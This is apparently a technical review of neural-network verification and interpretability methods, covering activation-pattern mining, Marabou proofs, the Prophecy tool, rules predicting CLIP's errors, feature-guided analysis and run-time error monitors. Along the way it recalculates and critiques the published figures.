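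At δ = 0.8 the coverage is 70% rather than 80% because δ applies to each neuron separately, while a point has to satisfy all the conditions together. The paper's formal definition requires at least a share δ of the training images to follow the whole pattern, but the algorithm, which Geng and colleagues describe as approximate, doesn't guarantee this. With hundreds of neurons, the gap between δ and the coverage becomes large.

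### Coverage against precision

Geng and colleagues mined patterns on a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and counted how many test images follow each pattern. Summed over the ten digits, their counts are as follows:

| δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches by images of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 of 10,000 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
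| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Lowering δ from 1.00 to 0.99 removes almost nine tenths of the wrong matches but also a fifth of the coverage. Lowering it further to 0.95 removes only 23 more wrong matches and loses 4,891 correct ones. At 0.90, the pattern for the digit 5 covers only 24 of 892 fives.

At δ = 0.99, an image fails to match its digit's pattern only if it puts at least one neuron into a state that at most 1% of that digit's training images share. The patterns therefore cover typical digits and leave out unusual ones, which an auditor would probably most like to know about. The paper gives no error rate for the 2,185 images that do not follow their own digit's pattern.

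At δ = 0.99, 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 follow the pattern, or 84%. Coverage is lower for every other digit, down to 71% for the digit 8, and is 78% for all ten digits together. The paper's abstract gives the coverage as "84% of the data on MNIST", which is the figure for the digit 1 alone.

### Which digits have a proof

The counts above can be made without a verifier. Geng and colleagues used Marabou, a later verifier by some of the developers of Reluplex, to prove a pattern. For one digit, 1, they report a proof over the whole input space that no image can follow the pattern at δ = 0.99 and receive a different label. The proof covers 959 test images, or 9.6% of the test set.

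The paper's own results show that following the pattern for 9 does not guarantee the label 9. Marabou searched the images that follow this pattern at δ = 0.99 and lie within a distance of 0.3 of an image the network reads as a 9. It found one for which the network gives the label 4 a score at least as high as the label 9. The paper reports neither a proof nor a counterexample for the complete patterns of the remaining eight digits.

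Geng and colleagues also report proofs that combine a pattern with a neighbourhood. They took seven images known to have adversarial examples within a distance of 0.05. When they considered only images that also follow the digit's pattern at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved the label for all seven at a distance of 0.05 and for six of the seven at 0.3. The paper describes these inputs as robust once a pattern augments them, but the network is no more robust than before. It still misclassifies the adversarial examples. They lie outside the pattern, but that helps only if something checks the pattern when the network is in use.

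Marabou also proved that at δ = 0.99 no image can follow the patterns of two different digits. At δ = 1.00, where coverage is best, the researchers could construct images that follow any two patterns at once, so those patterns do not separate the digits.

### An image labelled 7 that matches the pattern for 1

Geng and colleagues show a test image that follows their pattern for 1 but is labeled 7 in the dataset. If this is the proved pattern, the network must classify the image as a 1, whether or not that is correct.

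The researchers think the dataset is wrong. Their appendix shows more images like this, and they argue that a person would agree with the network about them. They may well be right, since some MNIST digits are badly written. But their argument depends on how people read a selection of images, not on the proof.

The paper's description of this example also conflicts with its counts. It calls the pattern verified, but the only verified pattern for 1 is the one at δ = 0.99, and according to the counts, no image of another digit follows that pattern. Eight images of other digits follow the looser pattern at δ = 1.00, which has no proof. The image labelled 7 may be one of those eight, in which case it doesn't illustrate a proved rule.

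### Small photographs

Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a convolutional network of 2,568 ReLU neurons. No pattern existed at δ = 1.00, so they used lower values and combined the patterns with neighbourhoods around seven images that had known adversarial examples. The table shows how many of the seven cases Marabou could prove.

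| Radius of the neighbourhood | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Geng and colleagues point out that a radius of 0.12 is ten times the usual bound, which makes the region 10^3072 times larger because each image has 3,072 input values. That figure is correct but of little use to an auditor, since nearly all of the added volume is noise.

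The CIFAR-10 results are also weaker than the digit results because Marabou checked only one rival class for each image, so a "proved" photograph could still receive one of the other eight labels. In addition, the paper does not report how many CIFAR-10 test photographs follow the patterns. On MNIST, coverage was 8% at δ = 0.90, so the three CIFAR-10 successes at the largest radius may depend on patterns that fit very few photographs.

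### Removing the neurons a proof doesn't need

The patterns from 2022 include every neuron that behaves consistently, whether or not it is necessary for the proof. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024; conference version 2025) describes three methods for finding minimal patterns.

Coarsen tries removing neurons one at a time, like the last step of iterative relaxation. This takes one verifier call per neuron.

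StochCoarsen removes many neurons at random and keeps the smaller pattern if the verifier can prove it. If the proof needs s particular neurons and each neuron survives with probability θ, all s survive with probability θ^s. When θ is close to 1, almost nothing is removed, and when it is much smaller, the proof nearly always fails. The researchers choose θ = e^(−1/s), which makes the chance of keeping all s neurons 1/e, or about 37%. The expected number of verifier calls then grows with s times the logarithm of the number of neurons.

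OptAdvPrune uses adversarial examples to choose which conditions to keep, and calls the verifier only at the end. A valid pattern must exclude every misread image, so it must keep at least one of the conditions that each such image violates. The method keeps every condition that any of its adversarial examples violates and drops the rest.

For the three digits in the main text, Coarsen gave these results on the same kind of network as before, with 1,024 hidden neurons:

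| Digit | Neurons as mined | Neurons after Coarsen | Test coverage as mined | Test coverage after Coarsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.51% | 98.78% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.11% | 98.59% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.24% | 97.45% |

StochCoarsen reached about 93% coverage with 25 to 33 verifier calls, while Coarsen needed more than 700. If these figures hold, the trade-off between coverage and precision is much less severe than the 2022 results suggested. Removing a third of the conditions recovers nearly all the lost images. The verifier still confirms the label, so images of other digits could match the pattern only if the network misclassifies them.

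However, some of these figures may be unreliable. The mined pattern for 1 covers 70% of the test images here and 84% in 2022, although the network and δ appear to be the same, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Its appendix gives results for the other seven digits, but the Coarsen figures are identical to the last decimal place within each of three groups: 2, 7 and 0; 3, 8 and 1; and 5, 9 and 4. These repeats must be copying errors, so the paper offers usable evidence for only three digits, or perhaps four.

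It is also not entirely clear what the verifier proved, because the digit results do not specify the kind of proof. The abstract refers to global robustness, which suggests a proof for every image that follows the pattern, but the paper's definition also accepts patterns proved only inside a neighbourhood. If the digit proofs hold only inside neighbourhoods, they may not guarantee the label of every image in the 98% that match the pattern.

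The same paper also measures how much of ACAS Xu's "weak left" region a proof can cover for head-on encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict".

| What the proof covers | Share of the "weak left" region |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern mined from the whole region | 26.36% |
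| That pattern after removing unneeded neurons | 32.43% |

Most of the rise from 4.23% to 32.43% comes from using patterns instead of boxes and from mining them on more data. Removing neurons accounts for the last six percentage points. Two thirds of the region is still unproved. The percentages measure area in one kind of encounter, not how often aircraft meet this way.

For large image networks, the method works only without its final step, verification, which the researchers write is currently impossible on a model the size of VGG-19. They applied OptAdvPrune to this photograph-recognition network, using 8,192 neurons in its last layers and five classes, including "box turtle" and "stone wall". The patterns had between 661 and 1,863 neurons and covered 23% to 41% of the test images. For two of the classes, coverage fell after the method removed conditions. This can't happen if the images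 are the same, so these figures also need checking.

Instead of giving a proof, the researchers generated 100 adversarial examples for each of a set of images that followed the patterns. None of these examples followed the patterns. This is encouraging, but the attacks aimed only to change the label, and an attacker who knew the pattern would also try to satisfy it.

### What a reader learns from 480 neurons

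The minimal pattern for 0 is a list of 480 neurons, each marked "on" or "off". It is a third shorter than the original list but no easier to understand, because none of the neurons has a name. A reader also can't conclude that these are the neurons that matter for recognising a 0. Several minimal patterns may exist for the same digit, and which one Coarsen finds can depend on the order in which it tries the neurons. Coarsen also keeps any neuron for which the verifier runs longer than five minutes.

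Comparing the lists for different digits doesn't help much either. In the 2022 paper, the pattern for each digit at δ = 0.99 shares between 83% and 91% of its neurons with the pattern of some other digit. The published figures don't show how many of these shared neurons must be in the same state in both patterns and how many must be in opposite states.

The researchers accept most of this. They leave the meaning of individual neurons to future work and argue that shorter patterns will be easier to translate into readable programs. That seems right. In their smallest example, a network that classifies breast tumours, Coarsen reduced two patterns from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32, while coverage of the test data rose from about 80% to about 95%. But they did not translate these patterns either.

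They also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a photograph that most affect the score of a class, and recomputed the highlights with only the neurons in the VGG-19 pattern. The new highlights were nearly identical to the original ones, while the pattern of a different class highlighted other parts of the photograph. This suggests that the selected neurons carry much of the information the network uses. But because the two sets of highlights are nearly identical, a person looking at the new ones learns nothing that the original ones didn't already show.

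Geng and colleagues proposed using a proved pattern as a certificate for a prediction, which doesn't require anyone to read the pattern. But anyone who has the image can run the network and see the label, so a proof that the network labels it 1 adds no information about that image. A match may still be a reason to trust the network more on an image, because at δ = 0.99 the network correctly labels 99.7% of the test images that match a pattern. That figure comes from counting labelled images and doesn't depend on the proof.

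Later work has tried to produce rules that people can read. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) describes two older ways to extract rules from a network. One fits a readable model, such as a decision tree, to the network's answers and ignores its internal structure. The other derives rules from the internal connections, but typically works only for very small networks because the search grows exponentially. *NEUROLOGIC* aims to combine the speed of the first with the faithfulness of the second, and to produce more abstract rules than a decision tree does. Shorter and more abstract rules would address the problem of the 480 neurons, but they would still need to be proved.

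## What the Prophecy tool proves on digits and measures on a vision-language model

Users of the 2019 prototype had to edit its code for each new kind of rule and call the verifier themselves. The Prophecy tool, which Gopinath and colleagues released in 2025, replaces this work with two commands, one that mines rules and one that passes a rule to the Marabou verifier. An outside auditor could therefore run it on somebody else's network and get the result "proved", but that proof could cover anything from a large region of inputs to a single image.

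### Three attempts at a proof

For a label such as the digit 5, the tool picks the rule with the largest support and, as the first section explained, makes up to three attempts to prove it, each on a smaller region. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest value among the supporting training images:

| Attempt | Inputs searched | Values allowed in the rule's layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all within the pixel ranges | all within the neuron ranges |
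| 2 | all within the pixel ranges | only those of one supporting image |
| 3 | one supporting image | only those of that image |

The first attempt covers only part of the region that the rule characterizes, although Gopinath and colleagues describe it as covering the whole region. Suppose a rule requires only that one neuron be above 10, and the supporting images gave that neuron values from 11 to 40. The search stops at 40, and it also limits every neuron that the rule leaves free. A new image that gives the neuron a value of 45 satisfies the rule, but the proof doesn't cover it.

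The second attempt proves almost nothing. The later layers of an ordinary feedforward network receive only the values of the rule's layer, so fixing all of those values also fixes the output. Running the network once on the supporting image gives the same output. The proof covers every input within the pixel ranges that produces exactly those values, but a second real image is very unlikely to produce them. This attempt can fail only if Marabou runs out of time.

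Each new attempt covers only the rival labels that Marabou has not yet ruled out, so a successful run can combine proofs about different regions. "The label is 5" might mean that 5 beats six rivals throughout the full ranges and the other three on a single image, so an auditor needs to see the region for each rival.

The postcondition that is proved can also differ from the one the tool mined. For digits, Gopinath and colleagues mined rules for images that the network classifies correctly, but Marabou checks only which label the network gives. They explicitly acknowledge a similar substitution for a network that predicts the noise of an aerofoil. They mined rules for inputs where the prediction is within 0.192 of the measured noise. Nobody has measured the noise for every possible input, so the proof instead checks whether the prediction stays within 0.192 of the range of outputs on the supporting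 data, which could be true of an inaccurate network.

### A rule for 5 and a rule for 2

The paper's main example is a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers, a layer of 32 neurons and a final layer of ten. It reports these results for two of the rules:

| | Rule for 5 | Rule for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 10 | 32 |
| Conditions | 12 thresholds | 15 on/off states |
| Support in the training data | 4,332 | 917 |
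| Recall on held-out images | 78.18% | 18.44% |
| Precision on held-out images | 100% | 94.66% |
| Rivals excluded in the first attempt | all nine | six of nine |
| Time | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |

The rule for 5 looks far better, but most of what it guarantees may follow directly from its conditions. It requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and caps the neurons for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 at values between 888.6 and 1,778.3. The paper doesn't call this layer of ten neurons the output layer, but it is the last layer described and has one neuron for each digit. If these neurons hold the network's scores, a reader can rule out every rival digit except 9 by comparing 2,202.6 with 1,778.3, without a verifier.

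Only the digit 9 still has to be ruled out, because its cap is 2,664. A score of 2,300 for 5 and 2,600 for 9 would satisfy the rule, and the network would answer 9, so the twelve conditions alone don't guarantee the label. Marabou's proof adds only that, within the ranges of the first attempt, 9 never outscores 5 when the rule holds.

The toy rule about C and D had the same defect, because it restated how the last layer chooses a label. The tool makes this defect more likely because it picks the rule with the largest support across all the mined layers, which favours layers near the output. An auditor who wants to learn something about the network should exclude the output layer before mining.

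The 78% recall is for the rule, and the proof covers a smaller region. The tool has an option to calculate how much data a proved region covers. The paper gives no such figure, but a rough lower limit can be estimated. If new images that satisfy the rule resemble the 4,332 supporting ones, the chance that a given pixel in a new image exceeds its previous maximum is at most 1 in 4,333. Pixel minimums can be ignored because no pixel can be darker than blank, and nearly every pixel is blank in some image of a 5. An image can therefore fall outside the region in 804 ways, one for each of the 784 pixels and two for each of the ten neurons, which can leave their ranges at either end. The chance that it does so is at most 804 in 4,333, or 19%. The proof should therefore cover at least four fifths of the images that satisfy the rule, or more than 60% of all fives. This coverage is good, but the rule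 has little content.

The rule for 2 is more informative because it concerns an earlier layer, but it covers less than a fifth of the twos. About one in nineteen of the held-out images that satisfy it is not a correctly classified 2. In the first attempt, Marabou excluded the labels 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, so the rule may still hold for those three. The paper doesn't report whether the later attempts ran. If they did, the tool could have reported this rule as proved too, even though it had excluded three of the labels only for the values of one image. The same lower limit is useless here, because with only 917 supporting images it allows the proved region to miss nine tenths of the images that satisfy the rule.

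Two examples can't establish a general trade-off, especially since these differ in digit, layer and type of condition. But they show that an auditor can't use proof time, or the fact that a rule was proved, to decide which rule is worth reading.

The published statement of the proof for 5 also has its inequality reversed, so as printed it means that every other digit outscores 5. The pseudocode has a reversed inequality too, and it stops at the first rival that Marabou can't exclude. That doesn't fit the reported run for 2, in which Marabou would have timed out on 0 before reaching 4. The paper's prose describes the procedure sensibly, so these are probably write-up errors. An auditor should still ask for the exact queries sent to Marabou and the results it returned.

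### Rules about when CLIP is right

Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, an OpenAI vision-language model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by choosing the best match from several captions. It correctly distinguished cars from trucks in 98.12% of 5,173 photographs.

The researchers selected 400 photographs that CLIP had classified correctly and 97 that it had misclassified. For each, they recorded the values at one point in the 18th layer of CLIP's image encoder. CLIP divides an image into 256 square patches and adds one position that gathers information about the whole image. Each of these 257 positions has 1,024 values, which gives 263,168 values per photograph. Prophecy took 81 seconds to mine rules for when CLIP is right and when it is wrong.

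| | Rule for "CLIP is right" | Rule for "CLIP is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 6 | 3 |
| Training precision | 100% | 100% |
| Training recall | 92.33% | 43.75% |
| Test precision | 66.99% | 36.36% |
| Test recall | 69.00% | 8.16% |

The researchers did not try to prove these rules, so the rules are at most validated. How well they did depends on how many of the test photographs CLIP had classified correctly. The paper doesn't give that number, but we can reconstruct it from the percentages.

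The reported precision and recall suggest that the test set contains 100 photographs that CLIP got right and 49 that it got wrong. For one rule, a precision of 66.99% and a recall of 69.00% fit 69 correct photographs out of the 103 that satisfy the rule and the 100 correct ones in the test set. For the other rule, 36.36% and 8.16% fit 4 wrong photographs out of the 11 that satisfy it and the 49 wrong ones in the test set. In the training set, a support of 277 at 92.33% recall implies 300 correct photographs, and a support of 21 at 43.75% recall implies 48 wrong ones. Together, the two sets would contain 400 correct and 97 wrong photographs, which are exactly the totals that the paper reports.

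On this reconstruction, the rule for "CLIP is right" performed as follows:

| Test photographs | CLIP right | CLIP wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the rule | 69 | 34 | 67.0% |
| Do not satisfy it | 31 | 15 | 67.4% |
| All | 100 | 49 | 67.1% |

Satisfying the rule made no difference to whether CLIP was right. The rule for "CLIP is wrong" was hardly better. CLIP got 4 of the 11 photographs it picked out wrong (36.4%), compared with 32.9% of the whole test set. Eleven photographs drawn at random would contain 3.6 errors on average, and four or more about half the time.

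The test is too small to prove that the rules are worthless. The 95% margin on the difference between 67.0% and 67.4% is about 16 percentage points in either direction, so the test could have missed a modest effect, though the results give no evidence of one.

The paper's summary score obscures this because it averages results from the training and test photographs. The rule for "CLIP is right" has an average F1, which combines precision and recall, of 82.00, but it scores 96.01 on the training photographs and 67.98 on the test photographs. A rule that always predicted that CLIP is right would score 80.3 on the test photographs.

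Precision also depends on the mix of photographs. The researchers used every error they had and only a fraction of the correct cases, so errors were far more common than in the full collection. If the rules behaved the same way on all 5,173 photographs, the rule for "CLIP is right" would have a precision of 98%, because CLIP is right 98% of the time. The rule for "CLIP is wrong" would flag about 363 photographs, and CLIP would be wrong on 8 of them. An auditor should therefore compare every reported precision with the share of all cases in the same dataset that satisfy the postcondition.

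### How a worthless rule gets a perfect training score

The rules' 100% precision on the training data is no evidence for them, because Prophecy keeps only decision-tree paths whose training examples all have the same outcome. The tree can find such paths very easily here because it has 263,168 values for each of 348 training photographs.

Suppose CLIP's errors were unrelated to its neurons' values. The chance that a given neuron's six lowest values all come from the 48 misclassified photographs is 48/348 × 47/347 × 46/346 × 45/345 × 44/344 × 43/343, or about 1 in 190,000. The chance is the same for its six highest values. With 263,168 neurons, this could happen in 526,336 ways, so we should expect two or three neurons to isolate six errors perfectly with one threshold by luck. A tree that combines several thresholds can isolate many more errors.

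*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this kind of false discovery throughout neural network research. The title refers to researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gives a comparable example in which some activations of a language model with random weights correlated "significantly" with whether 300 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

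Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that result. For harder cases, the paper recommends repeating the analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. With CLIP, an auditor could keep the list of 97 errors and mine new rules from the activations of a randomized copy. These rules would almost certainly reach 100% training precision too. If they also did as well as the original rules on test photographs, the original rules would not be evidence of anything CLIP learned.

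The neuron numbers give another reason to doubt the rules. If the researchers listed CLIP's positions in the usual order, with the whole-image position first, then neuron 139,445, which appears in both rules, is one value at a patch next to the centre of the picture. All eight neurons in the two rules would belong to individual patches rather than to the whole-image position, which CLIP uses to compare the picture with captions. The rules would then depend on eight fixed places in the picture, although a truck can appear anywhere. By the 18th layer each patch also carries information from elsewhere in the picture, so this doesn't refute the rules, but it makes it hard to think of a reason for CLIP's errors that they could express.

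### Separating cars from trucks first

An appendix to the paper describes an attempt to improve the rules by mining four groups instead of two, with cars and trucks separated. The published figures imply the same test set of 149 photographs, with 71 cars (21 misclassified) and 78 trucks (28 misclassified).

| Rule for | Test photographs that satisfy it | Of these, in the right group | Precision | Group's share of all photographs | Group's share of its own vehicle type |
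|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, CLIP right | 44 | 26 | 59% | 34% | 70% |
| Truck, CLIP right | 46 | 27 | 59% | 34% | 64% |
| Car, CLIP wrong | 5 | 1 | 20% | 14% | 30% |
| Truck, CLIP wrong | 7 | 3 | 43% | 19% | 36% |

The two rules for correct cases are clearly more precise than their groups' share of all photographs, but they may only be distinguishing cars from trucks. A rule that recognized cars perfectly, without separating CLIP's correct answers from its errors, would have a precision of 70% for "car, CLIP right", because CLIP classified 70% of the cars correctly. The mined rule reaches 59%. Only the rule for misclassified trucks exceeds the equivalent benchmark, with 3 hits where 2.5 would be expected. Together, the two rules for errors correctly identify 4 of the 49 misclassified photographs, as many as the earlier single rule did.

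All four rules first test neuron 396, which is in the whole-image position if the usual order applies. Low values lead to the rules for cars and high values to the rules for trucks. The whole-image position is a plausible place to find information about the type of vehicle, and the tool found this neuron among 263,168 candidates. For an auditor, this is the most encouraging result of the experiment, though it concerns what is in the picture, not when CLIP fails.

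### What the researchers claim, and what a better test would need

Gopinath and colleagues make modest claims for this experiment, which they call an initial investigation. They wanted to see whether Prophecy could scale to a vision-language model, and they write that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic that impacts VLM behavior". They presented the tool in the demonstrations track of ICSE, a software-engineering conference, in April 2026, and again wrote of potential in the abstract. The short running time supports the claim about scale, at least for mining, but the results on the test photographs don't support the claim about logic.

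A better test would compare the rules with a simpler signal, CLIP's own confidence. CLIP already gives each caption a probability, and a low probability for the caption it chooses is a warning sign that needs no extra computation. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) report in *ViLU* that this probability remains a strong baseline for predicting CLIP's errors when CLIP's accuracy is high enough, although CLIP is sometimes confident and wrong. It should work well here, where CLIP is 98% accurate on two classes. Gopinath and colleagues don't make this comparison, so even a rule that beat the base rate might have been less informative to an auditor than CLIP's confidence.

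A better test would also need far more data. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained a separate network to predict errors from the internal activations of several vision-language models, using samples from a collection built on over a million images. For a CLIP model the same size as the one Prophecy analysed, this network ranked a random error as riskier than a random correct answer 84.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70.9% on ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs (guessing would give 50%). Their tests included images they had deliberately corrupted or attacked, which may be easier to flag, so the figures aren't comparable with those for cars and trucks. They do suggest that CLIP's activations contain information about its errors, and that 348 training photographs were too few to find it.

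That predictor is not a short rule, and nobody has proved anything about it. Ma and colleagues make it partly readable by first rewriting the activations as 49,152 candidate concepts. For each image, the predictor uses the 300 most active. People then inspected 2,458 of the strongest candidates from one CLIP model by looking at the images that activated each one most. For 627 of these candidates, about a quarter, the images shared a recognizable class.

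## Rules about named features and rules used as run-time monitors

*FailSAE* first searched a network for concepts and then asked people to recognize them, which they could do for about a quarter of the candidates. Feature-guided analysis, which Gopinath and colleagues proposed in 2023, reverses the order. People first name a feature, such as a shadow on a runway, and then use decision trees to find neuron conditions that go with it. The conditions are no easier to read, but the rule's conclusion is now a feature that a person can picture. A more radical answer to unreadable rules is to have a program check them while the network runs, so nobody has to read them.

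### Shadows, skid marks and a centre line

The first test of feature-guided analysis used TaxiNet, a network that looks at a camera image of a runway and estimates how far the aircraft's nose is from the centre line and at what angle. Boeing owns the network. The researchers agreed on a list of features with domain experts and labelled 450 images by hand. They mined rules from half of the images and checked them on the other half. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, a replication study, reprint the results for twelve feature values, including these six:

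| Feature | Conditions in the rule | Precision on held-out images | Recall on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| Centre line absent | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| Shadow present | 3 | 100% | 69% |
| Dark skid marks | 2 | 94% | 44% |
| No skid marks | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Aircraft on the line | 6 | 14% | 46% |

All of these rules had 100% precision on the images they came from. According to Formica and colleagues, the rule for "no skid marks" was based on only five training images.

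The researchers suggested using the centre-line rules as a guard, because a network that follows a line can't be expected to work without one. The guard could reject images that satisfy the rule for "absent", or accept only images that satisfy the rule for "present". An auditor can compare these options using the rules' precision and recall, without examining any neurons. According to the table, the first guard would let through 88% of images without a centre line. The second would be stricter, but 7% of the images it accepted would have no line. Of the 2,000 images the researchers tested with the rule for "present", 1,822 satisfied it, so roughly 130 of those probably had no line.

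The most useful findings for developers depended more on the labels than on the rules. From the labels alone, the researchers learned that every image showed a cloudy day with good visibility, so nobody knew how the network would behave at night. They then compared the network's errors across features and found that it did badly on images with shadows or dark skid marks. The rules helped by extending the hand-made labels to unlabelled images.

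The other test used YOLOv4-Tiny, a network that detects objects for self-driving cars. Its training dataset already had labels such as "pedestrian moving" and "vehicle parked", so the researchers could use 4,000 images without labelling any themselves. The rules have 10 to 29 conditions, with an average precision of 74% and an average recall of 32%.

The layer they come from has 798,720 neurons, so a tree could easily find perfect training rules by luck, as it did with CLIP. But the published precisions show that at least one rule in each pair of "present" and "absent" rules carries real information. If both rules in a pair were worthless, their precisions would equal the shares of images with and without the feature, which add up to 100%. The precisions for pedestrians are 70% and 77%, which add up to 147%, and those for the other three pairs add up to between 141% and 160%. The precisions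 of the two CLIP rules, for "right" and "wrong", add up to only 103%.

Named features could also make proofs more meaningful. An engineer could write "if there is a shadow, the estimate is within one metre of the true position", replace "there is a shadow" with the mined neuron conditions, and pass the result to a verifier. The researchers left this for future work. The proof would cover the images that satisfy the neuron conditions, not the images with shadows. At a recall of 69%, it would leave out about three in ten images with shadows, perhaps the hardest ones.

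### What the labels really record

Formica and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments because TaxiNet, the retrained YOLO network and the code were not available. They wrote their own implementation and applied it to MNIST and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma, a blood cancer. Average precision on held-out images was 99.6% for digits and 99.4% for lymphoma, far above the earlier results. Recall was 60% for digits and 46% for lymphoma.

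However, the digit "features" are groups of classes. "Line" means the label is 1, 4 or 7, and "circle" means it is 0, 6, 8 or 9. Nobody checked whether each image contains a line or a circle, so a 4 with a closed top counts as a line. The network had already learned to separate these classes, which made these features easier to detect with rules than a shadow.

Many of the digit rules also restate the output, as Prophecy's rule for 5 did. For six of the ten digits, the printed rule begins with a condition on what is almost certainly the network's score for that digit. The rule for 1, for example, first requires neuron 1 of the last dense layer to be above 4.34.

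The lymphoma labels have a different weakness. Doctors had diagnosed 374 large images, which Formica and colleagues cut into 514,624 small patches. A patch from a diseased sample may show no sign of disease, so the diagnosis can't serve as its label. They therefore kept only patches that an existing network classified with a score above 95%, which removed 14% of the patches, presumably the most ambiguous. They apparently used that network's answers as the labels. If so, a precision of 99% means that the rules agree with the network on patches it classified with high confidence, and an auditor can't infer from it how often a pathologist would agree.

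Recall also varies widely from network to network. It averaged 60%, 76% and 82% on three networks trained on digits, and ranged from 67% to 90% across five versions of one lymphoma network, each trained on a different part of the data. Precision barely changed across the digit networks. An auditor would need to measure recall again after every retraining.

In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) raised recall by joining several rules for the same feature with "or", so that an image had to satisfy only one of them. An image can reach only one leaf of a decision tree, so rules from the same tree never overlap and their recalls add up. Joining the ten largest rules raised recall on held-out images by 26 percentage points for digits and 31 for lymphoma, and lowered precision by less than one point.

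Joining rules makes the result long. The best single rules for digits in the replication average 23 conditions, so ten rules of that size would have more than 200. In these experiments every leaf was pure, so joining all the rules for a feature would rebuild the tree's complete answer to "is the feature present?". Joining rules is therefore useful for a program that labels images but not for a person who wants to read the rule.

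### Borrowing names from a vision-language model

Labelling features by hand is slow, so later work takes the names from CLIP. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) maps the internal values of an image classifier to those of CLIP. It also defines a language for writing requirements about named concepts, and a verifier can use the map to check those requirements.

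Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used the same approach to look for faults. Their classifier sorts photographs into ten classes, such as trucks, ships and frogs. The map takes z, the list of values just before the classifier's final layer, and computes Mz + d. The researchers choose the matrix M and the vector d to bring the result as close as possible to CLIP's values for the same photographs. They can then check whether the mapped values for an image are closer to "metallic" or to "ears". With 18 concepts there are 18 × 18 = 324 such comparisons, whose results form a pattern for each image.

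At run time, a program compares a new image's pattern with typical patterns for right and wrong answers, and flags the image if its pattern is closer to those for wrong answers. Hu and colleagues report about 80% accuracy in detecting errors and images altered to fool the network.

The method doesn't need a feature label for every image, but people still have to decide which concepts matter for each class. The list has six concepts for trucks, including wheels and "rectangular", and one for frogs, "wet". A comparison is also weaker than a label, because "wet" can score higher than "metallic" in a photograph where nothing is wet, as long as "metallic" fits even worse. The concepts come from CLIP through a fitted map, so mistakes in either can look like mistakes in the classifier. A formal proof that goes through the map has the same weakness.

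A check that is 80% accurate can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right, and the check is 80% accurate on both right and wrong answers. The check would catch 40 of the 50 errors but flag 190 correct answers, so more than four in five alarms would be false.

Developers gain a clue about where to look for the source of errors. Hu and colleagues attribute about 40% of ordinary errors to the part of the network that extracts information from the image and 60% to the final layer that chooses the class. They also list the concepts that differ most between right and wrong answers, which could help a developer select new training images.

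### Letting a program check the rules

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a network's answers during use and warns when one may be wrong. Prophecy can build one, as it did for CLIP, by training a decision tree for each chosen layer to separate right answers from wrong ones. For each new input, every tree labels the network's answer "correct" or "incorrect", and the monitor reports the majority label, or "uncertain" if there is a tie.

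The monitor doesn't need the rules in readable form. Gopinath and colleagues report that running the stored trees directly, instead of searching a list of extracted rules, cut the monitor's running time by about 70% on average.

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, compared Prophecy with two other monitors:

- SelfChecker estimates from each layer which class the input most resembles, and raises an alarm if most of the selected layers disagree with the network's answer.
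- DeepInfer works backwards from a condition on the output to conditions on the input, and counts how many of them a new input violates.

They used 29 small networks that make predictions from tables of data about bank customers, credit applicants, house prices and diabetes patients, and one network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. They had to modify DeepInfer to handle photographs and SelfChecker to handle tables. Prophecy ran on both without changes.

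Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP is the number of wrong answers that the monitor flags, FP the number of correct answers it flags, FN the number of wrong answers it misses and TN the number of correct answers it lets through, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The study counts "uncertain" as an alarm.

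Prophecy comes last in the published figures. Its mean MCC on the tables is 0.31, compared with 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.41 for DeepInfer, and it scores only 0.062 on the photographs. But these figures appear to contain a mistake. The photograph network made 1,955 errors on the test set, so true positives and false negatives should add up to 1,955 for every monitor. They do for SelfChecker, but they add up to 4,401 for DeepInfer and 1,860 for Prophecy.

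For DeepInfer and Prophecy, FP + FN equals the network's true number of errors instead, and it does so exactly for all 30 networks. The likeliest explanation is that the tables have TP and FP the wrong way round for these two tools. We can swap them and recalculate:

| Monitor | Tables, published mean | Tables, recalculated mean | Photographs, published | Photographs, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
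| SelfChecker | 0.33 | not possible | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.626 | 0.218 |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.062 | 0.203 |
| Prophecy, balanced data | not tested | not tested | 0.497 | 0.470 |

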